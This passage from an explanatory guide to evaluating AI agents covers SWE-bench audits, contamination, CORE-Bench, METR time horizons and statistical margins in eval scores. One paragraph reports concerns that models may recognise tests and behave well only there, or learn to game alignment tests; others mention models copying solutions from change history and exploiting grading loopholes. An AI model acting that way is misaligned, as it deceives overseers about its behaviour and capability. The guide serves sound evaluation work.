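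The second change should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of the bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. An eval that runs a fresh session without a pause can't trigger this fault, however many tasks it contains. The team would need a task that simulates an hour's absence and then continues for several turns.

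The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks before release. During the investigation, staff ran a wider set of evals and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One eval showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report the size of that eval or how many others showed no drop, so the figure alone is modest evidence, but it was enough to justify removing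 an instruction meant mainly to save words.

Anthropic promised to run a broad evaluation suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence would go through a longer trial and reach users gradually. More staff would use the exact public version. Anthropic does not mention a test that resumes an idle session, which would most directly protect against the second fault. It credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

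### Planting the fault

For any fault that matters, a team can ask whether its suite would give a different result if the fault were present. OpenAI's offline evals contained nothing designed to detect sycophancy, and its A/B test may even have favoured it. The team also has to ask whether a different result would change its decision. Anthropic's evals showed the downside of lower reasoning effort, but the company made the change anyway.

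The most direct way to answer both questions is to run the suite on the normal product and on a deliberately damaged version, such as one that drops earlier reasoning or sends 1% of its requests to the wrong server. If both versions would pass the release rule, the suite would not stop that fault from being released. For sycophancy, OpenAI already had a faulty model well suited to this test, the withdrawn April version. It could check whether a new eval scored that model clearly worse than the version before it.

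Teams without a real faulty model can imitate one, for instance by adding an instruction to flatter the user. The imitation may be cruder than the real fault. Yan raised the same objection to asking strong models for deliberate mistakes. A suite that misses crude flattery will almost certainly miss subtle flattery, but one that catches crude flattery may still miss the subtle kind. A team also can't imitate a fault that nobody has imagined, so it still needs people who try the product freely and a way for users to report what they find.

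The same question arises in tests of whether a model might act against human interests, where a missed fault could be far more serious. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A model may recognise a test and behave well only there, so it could pass whether or not it had the fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists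 among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of alignment. If it has, a good score is as weak a reassurance as the thumbs-up ratings were in April 2025.

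## SWE-bench Verified: how a test set is repaired, wears out and is dropped

An evaluation suite can contain faults that make it fail good work or pass bad work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how long such faults can stay hidden even when many people look for them. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by removing faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and AI companies then used it as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

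### From a bug report to a task

Many programmers keep open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, on GitHub. Users report problems with the software in "issues", and developers propose fixes in "pull requests", which often include new tests to check the fix. Researchers built SWE-bench, released in 2023, from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 Python projects.

For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair. It edits the code, and the harness then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen, both described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request. They fail on the old code and pass once the developer's repair is in place, so they show whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the repair and show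 whether the agent has broken something else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups.

This kind of grading takes little extra work because the developers had already written the tests. But they wrote them to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion with colleagues. One task comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where a user noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The fail-to-pass test requires a warning in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the pull request, and an agent that has only the issue can't know those words.

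### The repair of 2024

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming able to act autonomously, which it treats as a potential risk. Impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

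Three developers rated every task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all.

About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI kept 500. It gave priority to tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, but there were only 45. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes. OpenAI also worked with SWE-bench's creators on a new harness, because errors in setting up the software had caused some correct solutions to fail.

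GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. A larger share of easy tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI published the developers' ratings so others could check its decisions.

The review could miss tests that were too lenient, because developers rated every task for overly strict tests but could report lenient ones only in an open comment field. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the tasks all came from public websites.

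### What was left to fail

Anthropic reports that leading models started at 30% or 40% on SWE-bench Verified (it gives both figures) and passed 80% within about a year. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

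It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests for pylint, a code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue |
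| The tests cover extra work that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | A pull request for sympy, an algebra library, fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

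A test this close to its ceiling also makes real progress look small. On the same assumption, a model that goes from 400 passes to 410 gains only two percentage points, although its failures on the 418 fair tasks drop from 18 to 8. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code-review software, was misled in a similar way. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until it replaced its short coding evals with longer, more complex ones.

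In 2024, 82 faulty tasks passed review even though three reviewers checked each one and any one of them could reject it. One likely reason is that the reviewers had no attempts by strong models to look at. A test can seem reasonable next to the repair it was written for, and its unfairness becomes obvious only when somebody finds a different repair that also works.

### Remembering the answers

OpenAI's other objection to the set was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination can be accidental, unlike the deliberate training that readers suspected was behind good pelican drawings. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the website-building tool Django, had tests that required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included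 the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the developer's fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. An LLM judge rated how much each model revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

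All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their repairs. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the repair, down to the line numbers. This is good evidence that each model had been trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI published only selected examples, not the number of tasks each model could reproduce, so we can't tell from them how many points contamination added to any score.

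Contamination does more damage when tests are unfair. A model is unlikely to choose the name `get_annotation` from the pylint issue alone, but it can supply the name if it has memorized the fix. Once models solve nearly all of the fair tasks, memorization becomes one of the few ways left to gain points. OpenAI therefore concluded that further improvement on the set increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

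Older coding benchmarks have the same weakness. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. The similar tasks may also be easier for other reasons, so this is less direct evidence of memorization than a model reciting a fix.

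OpenAI advises people who publish benchmarks to protect them with passwords and to add "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that let AI companies find the files and leave them out of training. It also recommends using tasks that experts write privately.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI advised other companies to report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI's test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair from memory. But scores on the 731 public tasks also rose, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

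In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and studied failed attempts at the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

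Some tests were too strict or covered requirements that the prompt had left out, as in the older set. Some prompts were misleading. Other tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass them. The engineers chose this weakness as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

Even without the tasks whose tests are too lenient, broken tasks make up roughly a quarter of the set, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 77%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks the reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed the missing requirement or known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Anthropic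 noticed a similar problem in its own evals, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left over from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this.

Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions in February and July but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores, as they could with the 2024 ratings. He wants every leaderboard to state how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests contain and how the owners checked for leaks. He also wants leaderboards to add a second score for any cleaner subset.

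Ganhotra also points out that companies kept publishing scores they had reason to doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-bench Pro result with a note about evidence of memorisation. It reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark whose contents it did not disclose. Outsiders can't check that result, and they can't check results on Willison's secret drawing prompts for the same reason.

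SWE-bench's website still listed SWE-bench Verified after the maintainers announced a newer benchmark in May 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page and uses only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems.

No single benchmark has replaced it. One candidate is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for the first version and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task by hand. Grading uses written criteria as well as tests, because a working repair can still be too badly written for a maintainer to accept.

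Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks in October. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, the highest score on that version, and the model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. These scores leave room for improvement, but low scores don't prove that the tasks are fair. The original SWE-bench also had low scores, partly because many of its tasks were faulty.

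### From 42% to 95% with the same model

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, first replaced the benchmark's standard agent harness with Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. Correcting nine tasks added the other 17 points.

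Several of the grading faults came from a sensible rule that failed in a special case. The benchmark's creators had run the code for each paper three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of one more run. For three runs, the usual formula is:

accepted range = mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the three results differ. If all three are identical, s is 0 and the range shrinks to a single number, so an answer that differs only in a distant decimal place fails. In Anthropic's example, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

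Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. Kapoor's team also removed a task because the paper's data was no longer at its web address. These faults had mattered little when the best agents scored about 20%, because the agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

The change of harness had a larger effect than the corrections, but a freer harness doesn't always help. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard harness than with Claude Code. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions hold stronger models back, but he does not know the cause. A team choosing a model for its product therefore has to test it in the harness it will use.

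Kapoor and Carlini found the faults among answers that the grader had marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise the score. OpenAI's February audit also concentrated on tasks that a model often failed. Neither method is good at finding graders that accept bad work. Kapoor mentions one such case, in which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench had counted empty responses as successes.

### METR's moving measurements

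METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it expects the model to complete half of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Anthropic reports that the instructions in several of METR's tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader accepted only higher scores. A fault like this can change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores, because a model that follows the instruction exactly fails while one that ignores it and keeps going can pass.

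In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite, which removed 15 of the 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. On the new version, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

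Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken some of this revision for progress. METR numbered the versions separately and published both sets of estimates. However, it recalculated estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some old ones were no longer available. Product teams have the same difficulty when a provider withdraws a model, because they can regrade its stored outputs but can't give it a new task.

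Even the larger suite soon became too easy. METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures and reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model succeeds at almost everything, a handful of long tasks determine that point. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in the analysis had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

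METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's agents had done better at finding faults in existing tasks. For now, a team can reasonably expect a model to help check its tasks, but not to design the suite.

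### What a small team can afford

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A shop with 40 tasks for its cancellation agent can't copy FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, which would come to 1,600 hours. But if two people review each of the 40 tasks for ten minutes, they will need only about 13 hours in total. The rest of the routine can be scaled down too:

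| Practice | Version for a small team |
|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Store a correct result for each task and run the graders on it |
| Review of tasks that nothing passes | Have a colleague try each one with only the information the agent gets |
| Reading transcripts | After a major change, read all the failures and some of the passes |
| Version numbers | Change the number whenever a task or grader changes, and record it with every score |
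| A held-back set | Keep about ten tasks out of sight while editing the prompt |
| A named owner | Give one person a few hours a month |
| A retirement rule | Write down when each task should be moved or deleted |

A reference solution shows that a task can be solved, but not that it is graded fairly. Every SWE-bench task came with the developer's own repair as a reference, and the graders still rejected some other correct repairs. The shop should therefore also test its grader on a correct result reached another way and on a wrong result. For the lamp order, a wrong result would be one where the agent also cancelled the kettle.

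Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result. Everything the grader checks should also be clear from the instructions. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. A colleague who tried such a task would probably notice the problem within minutes.

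Of these practices, teams may be most tempted to skip the held-back set. If the shop adjusts the agent's prompt until all 40 tasks pass, the agent may still do worse on other requests, even though the tasks are private and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Tuning a judge's prompt carries the same risk. Ten unseen tasks can reveal only a large gap, because chance strongly affects so few results. They also lose their value once somebody edits the prompt in response to their results, so the shop should use them rarely and replace them with new cases from its logs.

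CORE-Bench's creators did this on a larger scale. They prepared a second set of papers, kept the selection secret, and planned to use it when an agent passed 80% on the first. The benchmark's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also encrypts its downloadable transcripts, which helps keep the answers out of training data.

Ownership depends less on money than on someone having time for the work. Anthropic got the best results when a dedicated team maintained the shared software and product teams wrote most of the tasks. A small company can't spare a dedicated team, but one developer can maintain the software while support and sales staff suggest cases. Anthropic encourages such staff to add tasks themselves with the help of a coding agent.

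The shop can write its retirement rules when it writes the tasks. A task the agent passes in three consecutive releases could move to the regression set. A task that depends on a policy, like Guarino's question about the maximum SNAP benefit, should have a review date. If the shop starts letting customers cancel part of an order, somebody has to rewrite the old cancellation tasks before the next release, or the agent will lose points for following the new policy.

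## When a difference in scores is real: sample size, repeated trials and test machines

Even with sound tasks and graders, an agent's score depends partly on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company's engineers looked for the cause when their scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of their tasks were also failing because of machine problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

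Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's system used this amount as a strict limit and shut down any trial that exceeded it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. The engineers therefore ran the benchmark at six settings, ranging from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Between those two extremes, the rate of machine errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. If the settings made no difference, a gain that large would appear less than 1% of the time.

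Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. When the engineers raised the limit to three times the recommended resources, machine errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly moved, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, machine errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages, and under the strict limit they run out of memory before writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Raising the limit therefore makes the test more stable at first, but raising it further also makes the test easier.

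Six points is a large effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI, lists the top ten entries at between 77.3% and 84.7%, and losing six points would have dropped the leader to eighth place. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the test settings are documented and matched. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points in a test of 227 problems with ten trials each.

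In May, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, including some that agents had failed because of mismatched resources. For version 4.0, they adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. They also number versions so that users know to rerun old trials after a change to the tasks or machines, but only regrade them after a change to the graders.

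The shop's cancellation agent is unlikely to run out of memory, but its trials may time out when the database or model provider is slow. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it has not measured the effect. The shop can limit the problem by alternating trials of the old and new versions on the same machines and counting timeouts separately from wrong actions.

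### The margin around 80%

On identical machines, chance still affects the score. Suppose the agent passes 40 of 50 tasks, with one trial each. The standard error is roughly how far a measured pass rate p typically falls from the rate the agent would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/50) ≈ 0.057

A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the result is 80%, plus or minus about 11 points. The shop would need four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

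This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. If the shop collected them from past failures, they are probably harder than ordinary requests, and the margin of error does not account for that difference. A larger sample also does not correct faulty tasks or an LLM judge's errors.

Now suppose the shop edits the prompt and hopes to raise the pass rate from 80% to 85%. It can work out in advance whether its suite would show such an improvement. The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of tasks they need is approximately:

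tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If each version runs on its own random set of tasks, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2875, so the shop needs about 900 tasks per version.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

Comparing two versions of a prompt takes far fewer tasks if both are tested on the same ones. A task that is hard for the old prompt is usually hard for the new one too, so neither version gains from an easier set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this pairing a "free" gain in precision and recommends it wherever practical.

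With pairing, the comparison depends on the tasks whose verdict changes. Suppose 10% of verdicts change, with 7.5% going from fail to pass and 2.5% from pass to fail. The variance is then 0.075 + 0.025 − 0.05² = 0.0975, and the shop needs about 300 tasks. Some verdicts are likely to change without any change to the system, as 30 did between two identical runs by Banerjee and colleagues.

Pairing also gives a small team a simple check. If the edit made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. When six verdicts change and all six are improvements, the probability of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is about 3% by chance. For five improvements and no losses it is about 6%, and for five improvements and one loss about 22%. A team that goes from 40 passes to 42 therefore has very little evidence that the edit helped.

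If a team reruns only the tasks on which a new version did worse, some will pass the second time by luck, and the new version will look better than it is. The team should rerun both the old and new versions on every task, or at least on a set it chose before seeing the results.

Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how raw scores can mislead. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks by about 3 points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead, measured on 5,000 questions, is too large to put down to chance, even though counting wins would favor Dreadnought. One of Dreadnought's wins comes from a benchmark with 164 questions, where the confidence interval for the paired difference runs from 7.2 points ahead to 1 point behind.

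### Fifty tasks or a thousand

Published advice on the size of a suite seems to conflict. Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start. Miller suggests that new evals should contain at least 1,000 questions, and Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, gives the same minimum. Applying the sample-size formula to changes of different sizes removes most of the conflict:

| Change in pass rate | Tasks per version, separate sets | Tasks in total, same set for both | Verdicts assumed to change in the shared set |
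|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | about 40 | about 27 | 35% improve, 5% worsen |
| 80% to 90% | about 200 | about 110 | 12.5% improve, 2.5% worsen |
| 80% to 85% | about 900 | about 300 | 7.5% improve, 2.5% worsen |
| 80% to 82% | about 6,000 | about 2,000 | 6% improve, 4% worsen |

Anthropic's advice is for teams at the stage described in the first row. It says that early changes to an agent often have large, noticeable effects, and that more mature agents may need bigger and harder suites to reveal smaller ones. Wei is writing about benchmarks for AI researchers, who may run one repeatedly while training a model and will stop using it if the score jumps around between checkpoints. Miller's figure of 969 questions comes from a worked example of detecting a 3-point difference.

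Even 1,000 questions may be too few for that aim. Miller's worked example assumes that chance plays no part in how a model answers a given question. That assumption can hold when the evaluator can read the probability of each multiple-choice answer, but not when an agent makes one attempt at a long task. With the random variation that Miller assumes elsewhere for single attempts, the example requires almost 3,900 questions.

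A small product team can't write that many tasks. If two people each spent ten minutes reviewing every task, 1,000 tasks would take more than 300 hours between them. But the team doesn't need a precise score for every decision. If the agent cancels the kettle along with the lamp in one trial, the transcript may show why, and the team can fix the cause without knowing whether it affects 2% or 6% of orders.

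Regression tests also work well at this size if the decline is large. If the success rate on plain cancellations drops from 100% to 90%, a set of 20 tasks has an 88% chance of showing at least one failure. If it drops only to 98%, the chance is 33%. For small differences, a team with 50 tasks has to add tasks, try the change on some of its users, or decide on other grounds such as cost and speed.

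### Related questions and very small sets

A suite can contain less evidence than you would expect from the number of tasks. If a reading test has several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get every question about it wrong. Statisticians call these groups of related questions clusters. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for clusters. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

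When the shop words each of ten cancellation problems in five ways, the resulting 50 tasks form ten clusters. If all five wordings of a problem always pass or fail together, the 50 tasks provide only as much evidence as ten. The extra wordings can still show whether phrasing affects the agent. The shop should list which tasks belong together and treat each group as a unit when calculating the margin.

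Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these formulas make small tests look more precise than they are. The problem is clearest when an agent passes all or none of the tasks. If it passes 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is 0, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero.

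Bowyer and colleagues simulated many tests with known true pass rates and counted how often the intervals contained the truth. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test's results, also did badly. Two alternatives worked well for a single score: the Wilson interval (a formula from 1927) and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. For paired or clustered data, they recommend Bayesian methods and supply code.

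The simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the researchers drew the true pass rates from the same distribution that those intervals assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the ordinary formula is fine for tests with thousands of questions.

For 40 passes in 50, the usual interval runs from 69% to 91% and the Wilson interval from 67% to 89%, so the choice between them hardly matters. For 20 passes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so an agent with a perfect score on a small regression set could still fail one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, the shop would need about 300 independent passes in a row.

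### How far repeated trials help

Repeating each task is usually cheaper than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variation between tasks + variation within tasks/K) / number of tasks

Raising K, the number of trials per task, reduces the part of the variance that comes from the agent's inconsistency but not the part that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two trials per task cut the total variance by a third compared with one trial. Four trials cut it by half, and even unlimited trials would cut it by no more than two thirds.

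In another of his examples, a paired comparison on 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one trial per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited trials would lower this only to about 6.6. A team that runs 50 tasks five times each should average the five trials of each task and calculate the standard error from those 50 averages, not from the 250 individual results.

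Repeated trials also have to be independent. Anthropic warns that if several fail because of the same memory shortage, they count as one piece of evidence about the test machine.

Many researchers still run each task once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two agent harnesses. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, even though the benchmark has 500 tasks. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

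Turning down the model's "temperature", the setting for how randomly it chooses words, does not remove the noise in scores. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against changing the setting to reduce noise, because the team would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

Scores on long tasks can vary between runs much more than the average suggests. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, the same model scored between 0 and 0.679 in three runs from the same starting state. The researchers picked this case because it was striking. They attribute the variation to the many early decisions in a long task, which can send a run in a different direction, and this explanation is plausible for other agents too.

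### At least once, or every time

A team that runs several trials has to decide how to count them. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which the agent succeeds 75% of the time, with independent trials:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

pass@k suits a tool that can try repeatedly until something works, such as a coding agent whose attempts can be run against reliable tests. It is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends attention to pass^k, because users expect the same good behaviour every time. A customer whose lamp is still on order gains nothing from the agent's two successful cancellations for other people.

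A team cannot calculate pass@3 or pass^3 from a suite's average alone. An average of 75% could mean that the agent succeeds three times in four on every task, which gives a pass^3 of 42%. It could also mean that the agent always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, and then pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. The team would look for different remedies in the two cases, because the first agent is inconsistent and the second lacks particular abilities.

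*SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent, reports six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7% and averaged 17.94%. If every task had been equally difficult, the agent would have solved about 69% of them at least once in six runs. It solved 32.67%, because many tasks were too hard for it even with repeated attempts.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

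Google researchers built the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) to measure consistency. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. Under the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model must answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

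The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five succeeded on every family. When the models had to be consistent, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Four attempts at each of four prompts make 16 answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The leading models did so in a much larger share of families, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text.

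The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions in general. The benchmark is good for comparing models on their weak points, but the models would probably score higher on an ordinary sample of easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 432 of the prompts are private and that the researchers allow for the clusters by resampling whole families when they calculate margins of error.

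Small changes in wording affect other kinds of question too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on reworded problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had first answered correctly, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had first got wrong. Testing with a single wording can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

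Rojas also points out that small error rates add up when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the result, a job with 23 steps will fail slightly more often than it succeeds. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better, but the team has to test the whole job to find out how much better.

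### What published benchmarks report

Most academic benchmarks do not offer teams a model of good statistical practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that researchers rarely carried out statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewed articles came from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure mostly predates Miller's advice and does not cover benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

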